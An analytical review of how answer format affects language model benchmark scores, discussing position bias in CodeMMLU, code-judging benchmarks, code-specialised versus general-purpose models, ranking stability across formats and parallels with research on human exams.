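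In the earlier example of adding up odd numbers, the three tests were the lists [5, 8, 7, 1], [2, 4] and []. The expression that adds up the even numbers is right only for the empty list, so it would qualify as a distractor under this rule. The expression that counts the odd numbers is right for two of the three lists, so the rule would exclude it. A distractor can therefore be partly right, but the rule removes wrong programs that fail only in rare cases.

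Manh and colleagues then ran the test four times for each model, with the correct program always at A, then always at B, and so on. The table shows their results in percent, with the average of the four runs added.

| Model | HumanEval | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 40.5 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
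| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 45.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 93.9 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 42.9 | 0.6 | 54.9 | 70.1 | 12.2 | 34.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Instruct | 50.6 | 2.4 | 68.3 | 72.6 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 45.1 | 0.6 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 50.8 | 9.2 | 84.8 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 43.2 | 40.9 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56.1 | 1.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 53.7 |
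| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 72.0 | 6.1 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 22.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 58.1 |

CodeLlama-7B-Python scored 0.00% when the correct answer was always at A, 90.24% at B, 14.02% at C and 0.61% at D, because it picks B almost every time. Its average of 26.2% is about what guessing would give, yet it can write a correct function for 40.48% of the same problems. An evaluator would conclude that the model is far better at picking functions than at writing them if every correct answer were at B, and far worse if every one were at D.

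Manh and colleagues conclude that models do worse on HumanEval in multiple-choice form. Judging by average scores, six of the ten models do worse in that form and four do better, though CodeLlama-34B-Instruct scores only 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to mean anything with 164 problems.

Correcting the averages for chance changes the count again: only Mixtral still scores higher with options (44% against 40%).

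Position bias could explain much of this apparently strong support for the original claim. Most of these models almost never pick A. DeepSeek-Coder-33B was right 1% of the time when the correct answer was at A and an average of 71% of the time when it was in another position. A model that almost never picks A is effectively choosing among three options, and 71% corrected for three-way guessing is 57%, nearly the same as the model's HumanEval score of 56%. On that reading, the model is about equally good at choosing answers and writing code, and its apparent weakness at choosing comes from avoiding A.

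GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are better evidence for a real reversal because their scores depend much less on the position of the correct answer. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 80% at every position and averaged 75.0%, compared with 90.2% on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 averaged 49.2%, compared with 61.4% on HumanEval. Correcting for chance would make both differences larger.

Faulty answer extraction is still a possible cause. Manh and colleagues used simple search patterns to find the chosen letter and counted a response as unanswered if the patterns failed. Across CodeMMLU's coding-skill tasks, GPT-4o mini scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 54%. A capable model shouldn't do worse than guessing on ordinary questions, so the patterns may have missed some of GPT-4o mini's answers. The researchers also found that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its scores. They suggest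 that the extra reasoning led it to wrong answers, and they show examples. However, Molfese and colleagues found that search patterns also tend to miss more answers when a model reasons first.

Success on a problem in one format also poorly predicted success on the same problem in the other. Manh and colleagues suspect that HumanEval overstates what models understand, because models may have seen its solutions in training. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since the correct multiple-choice option is HumanEval's own solution, and a model that has memorised it should also find it easier to recognise. Weak agreement between the formats is unsurprising for the models with strong position bias, because whether they get a multiple-choice item right depends mostly on where the correct option appears.

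### Programs that are almost right

Picking correct code could still be harder than writing it. A model writing a function can use whichever correct form it knows best, but a model picking one has to judge code it didn't choose, and a wrong option may differ from a right one by only a few characters. For example, `sum(range(1, n + 1))` correctly adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, while `sum(range(1, n))` leaves out n.

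*ExecRetrieval* (2026), a test of code search, uses wrong functions of this kind. Each is a correct function with one small change, such as an off-by-one error, a wrong operator, swapped arguments or a missing check for an unusual input. The altered function must run normally and return a wrong result, so a crash can't reveal the error.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, describe a model that wrote a correct program but approved somebody else's incorrect one. The problem asks for the number no larger than x with the highest digit sum, or the largest such number if there is a tie. For 521, the answer is 499. The incorrect program lowers the first digit that isn't a 9 by one and replaces everything after it with nines. This works for both examples in the problem, 100 and 521, but it turns 48 into 39. Both have a digit sum of 12, so the answer should be 48. The model's own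 program avoided this mistake by starting with x and replacing it only when another number had a higher digit sum.

CodeJudge-Eval contains 1,860 programs, written by a range of language models for 457 problems. The model being tested sees one program at a time and picks a verdict from a list. In the easiest version, the verdicts are that the program is correct, that it doesn't compile, or that it has some other error. GPT-4o picked the right verdict 84% of the time, but always choosing "some other error" would score 81%. Mistral-Nemo scored 9.6%, the same score as calling every program correct.

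Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend macro F1, which gives each verdict equal weight however common it is. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51 and GPT-4o scored 38, compared with 26 for random answers. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 53, so part of its difficulty came from the unfamiliar task rather than the code.

Zhao and colleagues also compared writing and judging programs on the same problems. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 120 problems but judged other models' programs correctly for only 31 of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 107 and 36. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers don't fully explain when a problem counts as correctly judged. Each problem has about four programs. If a model has to judge all four correctly, then one that judges each program correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others,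 would succeed on only 24% of problems.

CodeJudge-Eval tests verification, which is harder than picking from a list. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead show the model two answers, exactly one of which is right. Their 5,352 pairs cover writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. They found that models did better when they compared two answers directly than when they scored each one separately, as expected from the formal argument. This suggests that CodeJudge-Eval's low scores would rise if models could compare programs side by side.

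CodeJudgeBench also suggests that close distractors matter. All the models that Jiang and colleagues compared across benchmarks scored substantially lower on its code-writing pairs than on those from earlier tests. The wrong programs in the earlier tests often came from weaker models such as GPT-4o, while those in CodeJudgeBench came from stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mistakes are often subtle. The programming problems also changed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the distractors. Swapping the order of the two answers could also change accuracy considerably.

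Distractors can also make an item easier if they look different from the correct answer. In *SWE-QA* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about code, a language model rewords the correct answer to match the distractors' style. CodeMMLU's HumanEval items put a human-written solution next to three distractors from language models. If the difference in style gave the answer away, it would have reduced the reversal that Manh and colleagues report.

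### Tracing what a program does

A model choosing between a correct function and a near copy often has to work out what each one returns for some input, without running either. In code mode on the atmospheric problems, by contrast, the model only has to write out the solution method, and Python does the arithmetic.

Early models were bad at tracing code. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models on 530 questions from Python courses. The best of them, text-davinci-003, got 78% of the questions without code right and 60% of those with code. The type of question made a bigger difference. The model correctly answered 11 of the 13 fill-in-the-blank code questions, but only 53 of the 110 on predicting a program's output.

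One example is a short program that asks the user for a number and divides it by the number of characters typed. Entering 22 gives 22 divided by 2, or 11, and entering 0 gives 0 divided by 1, or 0. The program also contains a division-by-zero error message that can never appear. ChatGPT explained the program correctly line by line and wrote a working version of it from a description. But when asked whether the output for 0 would be "0.0" or the error message, it chose the error message.

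Savelka and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Training text contains a lot of code alongside comments and documentation about its purpose, but probably few records of what happens at each step when the code runs. A model could learn from this to write a program for a given purpose without learning to trace what the program does at each step. The researchers also didn't ask the models to write out their reasoning, which would have given the models a chance to trace the steps.

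PythonIO tests only tracing, by having models pick a program's output from four options. Zhang and colleagues took the distractors from wrong outputs that other language models had produced. They read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the tested models had to do all their tracing before producing any tokens. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored highest at 70%, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat got 51%, and many smaller models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

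Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 82% on HumanEval, according to Manh and colleagues. The difference between this score and its PythonIO score isn't evidence that models do better without options, because the two benchmarks test different skills. PythonIO also has no version in which models write the output themselves, so its results can't show whether the options raised or lowered the score. Judging by results on other numerical questions, the options probably raised it.

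Models that reason at length can now trace a program in writing before choosing an answer. Jiang and colleagues found that such models were consistently better at picking the correct one. Even the small Qwen3-8B beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that were specially trained as judges. The older reversals, such as those of the CodeLlama models, may therefore be a poor guide to how current reasoning models would do on the same items.

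### How familiar the writing task is

HumanEval also favours writing code over answering multiple-choice questions because short Python functions are among the most familiar things a language model can be asked to write. If familiarity matters, this advantage should shrink or disappear for less common programs.

*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse at writing code than at repairing syntax errors or explaining concepts. Functional programming builds programs mainly by combining functions, and models have probably seen less of it than of everyday Python. The best models earned only a B for writing code, and several smaller ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored three to four letter grades lower on it than on the other tasks. These grades show that writing code isn't always the easiest task, but they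 don't measure a format gap because the three tasks used different questions.

The atmospheric problems require only short, simple programs, but their content is unfamiliar. The model has to choose the right formula and apply it under the right conditions. If it makes a mistake in either step, it may still pick the correct answer from a list of four numbers, which helps explain why providing options raised scores so much on these problems.

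Choosing can also be the unfamiliar task, especially when it depends on somebody's preferences. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real software issues with competing proposals from developers, where the model had to pick the one the project had chosen. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time. A model with only 8 billion parameters reached 53% after training on similar decisions, so practice at choosing made up for a large difference in size.

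In a separate test, a coding agent resolved about 49% of issues on its own, and 56% when it could follow a plan that GPT-5 had combined from several proposals. The agent gets credit for any solution that resolves the issue, but a choice counts as correct only if it matches the project's own, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 is worse at choosing a solution than an agent is at writing one. In 339 project decisions that Tan and colleagues studied, the most common reason for preferring a proposal, in 43% of cases, was risk and safety, for example because the change was small and easy to check, so some of the rejected proposals might have worked just as well.

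## General-purpose and code-specialised models under each format

Developers make a code-specialised model by training a language model mainly on program code, often starting from a general-purpose model. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues report in *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments* (2025) that such models write short programs well but do badly on multiple-choice questions about programming. If that holds generally, which type of model looks better at programming can depend on the test format.

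Tests of code have combined multiple-choice and open-ended tasks since at least 2023, when Fu and colleagues published CodeApex. Manh and colleagues list CodeApex as having both kinds of task, but still describe their own multiple-choice test for code as the first. Raihan and colleagues make the same claim about theirs.

### Eight models on introductory programming

Raihan and colleagues collected 219 Python exercises, 118 from practice websites and 101 from online university courses, with at least five tests for each. They added 100 multiple-choice questions from courses by the Georgia Institute of Technology and Meta. In one question, a function returns `x * 2`, and the model must choose the output of `print(func(3))` from 6, 3, 9 and None.

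The table shows the scores of eight models. The column for writing code gives the average pass@1 over four sets of problems: HumanEval, MBPP, and the study's own two sets of exercises, one from websites and one from courses.

| Model | Type | Writing code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 88.5% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | General | 77.3% | 54% |
| MagiCoder 7B | Code | 75.1% | 17% |
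| WizardCoder 15B | Code | 73.0% | 8% |
| CodeLlama 13B | Code | 65.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 45.5% | 52% |
| StarCoder 7B | Code | 41.0% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | General | 35.4% | 36% |

General-purpose and code-specialised models write code about equally well, averaging 62% and 64% respectively. On the multiple-choice questions, the general-purpose models average about 55% and the code-specialised ones about 10%.

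Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The formula is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of their squared differences in rank. Mistral, for example, comes eighth at writing code and fourth at multiple choice, which adds 16 to D. For all eight models, D is 40 and the correlation is 0.52. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 come first and second in both rankings, so leaving them out doesn't change D, but the correlation for the remaining six models falls to −0.14.

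With six models, −0.14 is too close to zero to show that the rankings are reversed. The overall figure also doesn't show how closely the rankings agree within each type. The four general-purpose models come in the same order in both columns. Among the four code-specialised models, only WizardCoder and CodeLlama change places, and they differ by two multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the low multiple-choice scores of the code-specialised models as a group.

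Raihan and colleagues draw two conclusions about format that seem to conflict. They write that multiple-choice questions are generally easier for models than open-ended ones, and suggest the reason is the "additional context and limited answer set". They also conclude that models generate code more reliably than they answer multiple-choice questions.

The claim that multiple choice is easier is based on a comparison with MathQA, a different set of questions. Six of the eight models scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than on MathQA, but the average difference was only about 5 points, and the paper's test showed no significant difference between the two sets.

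The claim that models are better at generating code is based on comparing multiple-choice questions with programming exercises, which are also different questions. The claim depends mostly on the code-specialised models, which scored 53 points higher on average when they wrote code. The general-purpose models scored only 7 points higher, and two of them, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, did slightly better on multiple choice. Both conclusions could be true, since they compare multiple choice with different things, but neither comparison measures a format gap.

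### Whether the low scores reflect knowledge

All four code-specialised models scored below 25%, the usual chance level for four options. Chance could be lower here, because the prompt allows "one or multiple correct answers". Four options can form 15 non-empty sets, so a random choice of set would be right only about 7% of the time. StarCoder, WizardCoder and CodeLlama scored 6%, 8% and 10%.

The sample questions in the paper each have a single correct answer, and a model that picked one option at random would get at least a quarter of them right. The low scores suggest that the models often picked several options, or wrote code or an explanation without choosing one. Trouble with option letters is a less likely cause, because the sample prompt lists the options with bullets instead of letters.

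The marking may have added to the difference. Raihan and colleagues isolated the code in the programming responses by hand, so a model didn't lose credit for adding an explanation. They don't say how they identified the chosen option in a multiple-choice response, or whether a response naming both the right option and a wrong one got any credit.

Reading the responses would show how many contain a clear choice. The researchers could also repeat the test, telling the model to pick exactly one option, and ask the same questions without options. A model that correctly writes 6 when asked what `print(func(3))` outputs, but gets the multiple-choice version wrong, has trouble with the format rather than with Python.

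CodeMMLU already provides a partial check, because it includes similar models and about 12,000 questions on programming knowledge. These are some of the scores that Manh and colleagues report for models tested without examples in the prompt:

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | CodeLlama 13B Instruct | StarCoder2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and libraries | 78% | 75% | 72% | 64% |
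| Language syntax | 35% | 31% | 29% | 28% |
| Software principles | 47% | 42% | 39% | 34% |
| Databases | 53% | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Other topics | 50% | 43% | 39% | 36% |

The two general-purpose models beat the two code-specialised ones in every subject, but by only 2 to 15 points, compared with 26 to 46 points on the introductory questions. The versions may not match exactly, and two of CodeLlama's scores are the same as those of its 7-billion-parameter version, which could be a copying error. Even so, it's hard to believe that a model that gets half the database questions right can answer only 6% to 10% of beginners' Python questions.

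### The same problems in both formats

In CodeMMLU's matched comparison on HumanEval problems, the code-specialised Phind-CodeLlama 34B scored 72% at writing functions, well above the 40% of the general-purpose Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral scored higher when the models had to pick the correct function in multiple-choice questions, with 58.1% to Phind-CodeLlama's 54.6%.

Mixtral's 3.5-point lead on the multiple-choice questions depends on where the correct answer was. Mixtral was about 17 points ahead when the answer was at A or D, but Phind-CodeLlama was 16 points ahead at B and 3 points ahead at C. Without the runs where the answer was at A, an option Phind-CodeLlama almost never picked, Mixtral scores 70% and Phind-CodeLlama 71%, so the results don't establish that Mixtral is better at recognising correct functions. With or without those runs, Phind-CodeLlama's 32-point lead at writing functions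 disappears on the multiple-choice questions.

Specialisation may not be the reason, since the two models also differ in size and family. In a broader comparison, Manh and colleagues ranked 24 models first by HumanEval score and then by overall CodeMMLU score. Six of the seven code-specialised models ranked lower on CodeMMLU than on HumanEval, compared with six of the 17 general-purpose ones. DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct fell furthest, from 8th to 23rd.

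Answer extraction may account for part of these changes. CodeMMLU includes 6,006 four-option questions about what happens when a program runs. Most of the open models scored below 10% on them, including general-purpose models such as Mixtral and Mistral 7B. Guessing would score 25%, so the overall ranking probably depends partly on which models gave answers that the search patterns could match.

The clearest evidence of a format failure comes from DeepSeek-Coder 33B before its instruction training, the stage in which a model learns to carry out requests. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 0% in four of CodeMMLU's five knowledge subjects. With a few solved examples, it scored between 29% and 75% in those subjects, close to the results of the instruction-trained version without examples. CodeLlama 13B Python, another code-specialised model without instruction training, rose from 0% to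 63% on frameworks and libraries. These models can't have learned thousands of programming facts from a few examples, so they must have learned how to answer.

### Newer models and their general siblings

A cleaner way to measure the effect of specialisation is to compare a code-specialised model with a general-purpose model of the same family, generation and size, such as Qwen2.5-Coder 14B with Qwen2.5 14B. Manh and colleagues tested both on multiple-choice questions, and *PROBE* (2026) tested both on writing programs for a different set of problems.

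| Task | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Options: frameworks and libraries | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Options: language syntax | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| Options: software principles | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Options: databases | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Options: other topics | 58.1% | 55.5% |
| Options: choosing a finished function | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Options: choosing a repair | 38.2% | 55.3% |
| Options: predicting what happens when a program runs | 41.9% | 31.4% |
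| Writing Python | 38% | 44% |
| Writing C++ | 35% | 42% |

On multiple-choice questions, the general-purpose model scores higher on four of the eight tasks and the code-specialised model on the other four. The code-specialised model's 17-point lead at choosing repairs is based on only 76 questions, while its 11-point deficit at predicting what happens when a program runs is based on 6,006 questions. It leads by 6 or 7 points when writing programs. These differences are all much smaller than the 45-point difference between the two types of model on the introductory questions.

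The larger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B also does well on multiple-choice questions. The summary table in Manh and colleagues lists the same four scores for it as for GPT-4o, which looks like a copying mistake. The detailed results list the two models separately, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B is slightly ahead in all five knowledge subjects, by at most 2.3 points.

The errors in *PROBE* suggest that specialisation helped the 14-billion-parameter model mainly by reducing the number of programs that failed to compile or crashed. In C++, 26% of the general-purpose model's programs failed to compile, compared with 11% of the code-specialised model's. About 47% of each model's compiling programs passed the tests, but this is only a rough comparison because those programs may have been for different problems. In Python, 17% of the general-purpose model's programs crashed, compared with 8% of the code-specialised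 model's. If the main benefit is fewer broken programs, CodeMMLU's HumanEval items can't measure that benefit, because every option is already a program that runs.

Specialisation can matter more in smaller models. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder 3B with pipelines in which general-purpose models of 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote and revised code. The code-specialised model solved 132 problems at the first attempt, while three of the general-purpose pipelines solved between 69 and 78. Revising every attempt broke 14% of its correct programs, compared with 43% to 62% in the other pipelines. This is some evidence that the code-specialised model was better at recognising when a program needed no changes, though the study didn't test this with multiple-choice questions.

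Developers still release code-specialised models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists Qwen3-Coder-Next and Kimi K2.7 Code alongside general-purpose models from the same families. Developers now advertise coding scores for these general-purpose models too, so the two labels are less useful for predicting what a model can do than they were in 2023.

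The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares its model with Qwen3-Next, a general-purpose model built from the same pretrained base. Some of the results are:

| Test | What the model must give | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | An option | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | An option | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| GPQA | An option | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| SuperGPQA | An option | 58.7% | 57.5% |
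| EvalPlus (short functions) | Code | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | Code | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | Code | 52.9% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | A number | 69.6% | 83.1% |

The code-specialised model scores within 1.3 points of the general-purpose model on every multiple-choice test. The gap varies much more on tests with written answers, where the code-specialised model is slightly worse at writing short functions but much better at editing code and at competition maths.

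The comparison doesn't seem to understate the general-purpose model's performance. Hugging Face's page *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct* lists the model's MMLU-Pro score as 80.6%, close to the figure in the table.

These results suggest that a model can be specialised in code without becoming worse at answering multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice tests cover general knowledge and science, so they don't directly test whether the split on programming questions persists. Testing this would require giving both models the same programming questions with and without answer options.

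Results on finding security flaws in code are also mixed. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) compared five code-specialised models with general-purpose counterparts and found that neither kind was consistently better. When the prompts included examples, all the code-specialised models did worse on one task and better on two others. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on every task, but R1 is a reasoning model, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation.

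### Why older code-specialised models did badly with options

Training on code doesn't by itself make a model worse at answering multiple-choice questions. When Robinson and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on code, was about twice as consistent as GPT-3. Results from the newer Qwen models support the same conclusion.

Model size doesn't explain the results on the introductory questions either. Mistral 7B beat WizardCoder by 28 points and CodeLlama by 26, though both of those models have about twice as many parameters. The comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is less informative, because OpenAI hasn't published their sizes and these two models also wrote the best code.

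A lack of general knowledge explains low scores on broad tests such as MMLU better than it explains low scores on questions about Python. A model can work out that `func(3)` returns 6 without knowing any history or biology. CodeMMLU's knowledge questions draw more on topics that a model could learn from textbooks and documentation. General-purpose models have a smaller lead on those questions, and that lead may partly reflect their broader training.

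A study that appears to show the opposite probably has the direction of its results wrong. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) concludes that CodeLlama 34B beats the best of several smaller general-purpose models by 11.67 points on MMLU and by less on three other multiple-choice tests. Its summary table gives the size of each difference but doesn't show which model was ahead.

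The 11.67-point lead that Das and colleagues report for CodeLlama 34B on MMLU doesn't fit other published scores. They name Llama 3 8B as the best general-purpose model on MMLU, ahead of Mistral 7B, and Manh and colleagues list a version of Mistral 7B at 62.5%. CodeLlama 34B would therefore need about 74% or more. But Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives only 59.67% for the much larger CodeLlama 70B, on the leaderboard that Das and colleagues used. Llama 3 8B more likely had the lead. Das and colleagues also report an 11.45-point lead for CodeLlama 34B on GSM8K, but they state elsewhere in the paper that code-specialised models generally fail at mathematical reasoning.

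If the differences are reversed, a code-specialised model scored lower on general knowledge than general-purpose models a quarter of its size. That would fit the idea that older code-specialised models lacked broad knowledge, and the study would no longer be evidence that training on code improves general reasoning.

Weak instruction following best explains the very low scores. DeepSeek-Coder 33B went from 0% to as much as 75% when given a few examples, which neither size nor missing knowledge can explain. Weak instruction following may also explain StarCoder's 6% on the introductory questions, if the researchers used a version without instruction training.

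MagiCoder and WizardCoder did have instruction training, so their low scores need a slightly different explanation. Their developers trained them mainly on requests for code, which may have taught them to respond with code even when a prompt asks for a choice. Raihan and colleagues similarly suggest that the low scores come from specialisation in structured code generation. Liu and colleagues' training experiment makes this plausible, since practice in one answer format did little for another, but it remains a guess without the models' responses.

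The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes training that should avoid this problem. The Qwen Team warns that heavy use of synthetic data, which models generate for particular tasks, can make a model too specialised. The team therefore relied mostly on natural text and code, and added questions and answers, general instructions and many response formats. It didn't test how much each part helped with multiple-choice questions, so the close match with Qwen3-Next doesn't show which parts mattered.

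A model's age matters mainly because developers have changed how they train code-specialised models. The older StarCoder2 learned mostly from code from the start, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder began as a general-purpose model before specialising in code. In the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5-Coder 3B scores 53% on ARC-Challenge and 71% on HellaSwag, compared with 34% and 48% for StarCoder2 3B. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder beats StarCoder2 3B on all four general tests in that comparison, with 45% on ARC-Challenge and 62% on HellaSwag.

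## How the format changes rankings and apparent progress

People mostly use benchmark scores to choose between models or to see whether a new model is better than the last one. A format gap matters little for either purpose if it is the same for every model. If every model scored 15 points lower when the answer options were removed, their order wouldn't change.

Two models swap ranks when the leader's format gap exceeds the other's by more than its lead. For example, if one model scores 80% with options and another scores 75%, and their format gaps are 20 and 10 points, the second leads by 65% to 60% without options. Random guessing alone can't cause this, except by luck. If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest from k options, guessing adds (1 − p)/k to its score on average, and the total still rises with p. With four options, guessing reduces a 20-point difference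 in knowledge to a 15-point difference in scores. Unless the change is due to luck, something must help some models more than others, such as skill at working backwards from the options.

### Rankings that change

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats on their filtered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, the models that fell considerably without answer options included Gemma 3 27B and R1 Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. On GPQA-Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku climbed.

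The researchers tested these changes for significance with compact letter display, a method that gives two models a shared letter if their scores don't differ significantly. They report that several models changed rank significantly, but they mark these changes only in their charts, so some of the models named above may have changed rank by chance. A score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points on the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions and about 4 points on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions.

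Chandak and colleagues also ranked the models on the unfiltered benchmarks. They argue that questions that can't be answered without their options add noise to every model's score, which matters less for a ranking than for the scores themselves. On the full MMLU-Pro they found more significant changes. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B dropped considerably, which neither had done on the filtered questions. The full benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so its scores are roughly five times as precise and can reveal smaller differences. But the questions that need their options may also hurt some models more than others, for example if one model is better at guessing what kind of answer the question writer wanted.

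The choice of grader doesn't explain the new order. When the researchers used three different models for answer matching, a few ranks changed, but none significantly.

Chandak and colleagues' explanation is that companies optimise proprietary models for chat, where users don't supply options, while developers of open models are judged by multiple-choice benchmarks. This is plausible, because Liu and colleagues found in a training experiment that practice on multiple-choice questions can raise the multiple-choice score without changing the open-ended score. But Chandak and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and the two groups of models differ in other ways. For example, R1 Distill Llama 70B is a reasoning model, and Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models gain more from seeing the options. That could explain its fall even if its developers had the same aims as the developers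 of proprietary models.

### Rankings that hold

The news study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ranked the chatbots in the same order in both formats. Its main part ran for two weeks in February 2026 and used only multiple choice. To check whether the format mattered, the researchers added one more day, April 6, and wrote 25 questions from that day's BBC reporting in each of six languages. Six chatbots with web search answered the 150 questions twice, once with five options and once without. Three language models graded the written answers against the reference answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them.

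The six chatbots' average score fell from 86.9% with answer options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Guessing explains about 6 of the 16 or 17 points lost. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader the researchers used. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

However, the gap varied from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, with Grok 4 at 13 and GPT-5 at 15. The models kept their order partly because the weakest one lost the most, which pushed the scores further apart. The scores were also well spread to begin with. In the February test they ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, whereas a leaderboard of 17 models usually has several within a point or two of each other.

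In Arabic, GPT-5 scored 32 points lower without options, about twice its overall gap, but with 25 questions per language that is a difference of only eight answers. Gemini 3 Pro's results cover 100 questions in four languages, because the data for Hindi and French were incomplete. In February, every model scored lowest in Hindi, so leaving Hindi out probably raises Gemini 3 Pro's scores in both formats.

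GPT-4o mini had opposite results in the two studies. It rose in Chandak and colleagues' ranking when the answer options were removed, but had the largest format gap of any model on the news questions. The news study used a version with web search, and its questions were about events the model had to look up. A model's format gap on one test apparently doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

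### What research on human exams adds

Education researchers have studied the same question for decades. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Michael Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations between the two formats from 29 studies. The correlations varied widely, mainly because of how the researchers had written the questions. When both formats used the same question text, the average correlation approached 1. It was significantly lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written part consisted of essays.

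These are corrected correlations. Every test score contains some random error, which makes two tests look less closely related than the abilities behind them. The standard correction divides by the tests' reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test is with itself:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is about 0.91. The corrected value describes how closely students' rankings would agree if both tests were perfectly reliable. Their rankings on two real exams would agree less closely.

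Scores with and without answer options can have a correlation near 1 and still have very different averages. If three students score 90, 80 and 70 with options and 60, 50 and 40 without, the correlation is exactly 1, because it depends only on whether the scores rise and fall together. Traub and Fisher made the same distinction in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977). They gave 199 eighth-grade students maths and verbal questions in a written format and two multiple-choice formats, and asked whether the formats measured the same attribute, allowing for differences in scale and amount of error. They found little effect of format in maths and weak evidence that the written verbal questions measured something different.

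Two formats can rank many pairs of models differently even when their scores are highly correlated. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that a random pair of models changes order is arccos(r)/π, which is about 10% for r = 0.95. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so about 14 pairs would change order, mostly those with similar scores.

There is also reason to doubt that the human results apply to models, because a correlation depends on how much the test-takers differ in ability. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each format adds its own independent variation with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the formats is 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92. If ability has a standard deviation of only 3 points, as it might among the best models of a given year, the correlation falls to 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, even though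 the formats haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between written and multiple-choice maths scores, but their models varied widely in strength, so this is weak evidence that the two formats would rank the best models in the same order.

Models can also fail at a format in ways that students who know the subject don't. Some code-specialised models scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions, apparently because they didn't choose an option at all. Students who sit an exam have usually had similar schooling, but developers train their models on different mixtures of data, some of which contain far more multiple-choice practice than others.

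### Saturation and small leads

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In the February news test, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 98.0% on the Russian questions and 97.7% on the Arabic ones. The study suggests that some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions and news sources that changed after publication. If so, even a perfect model might not score much higher.

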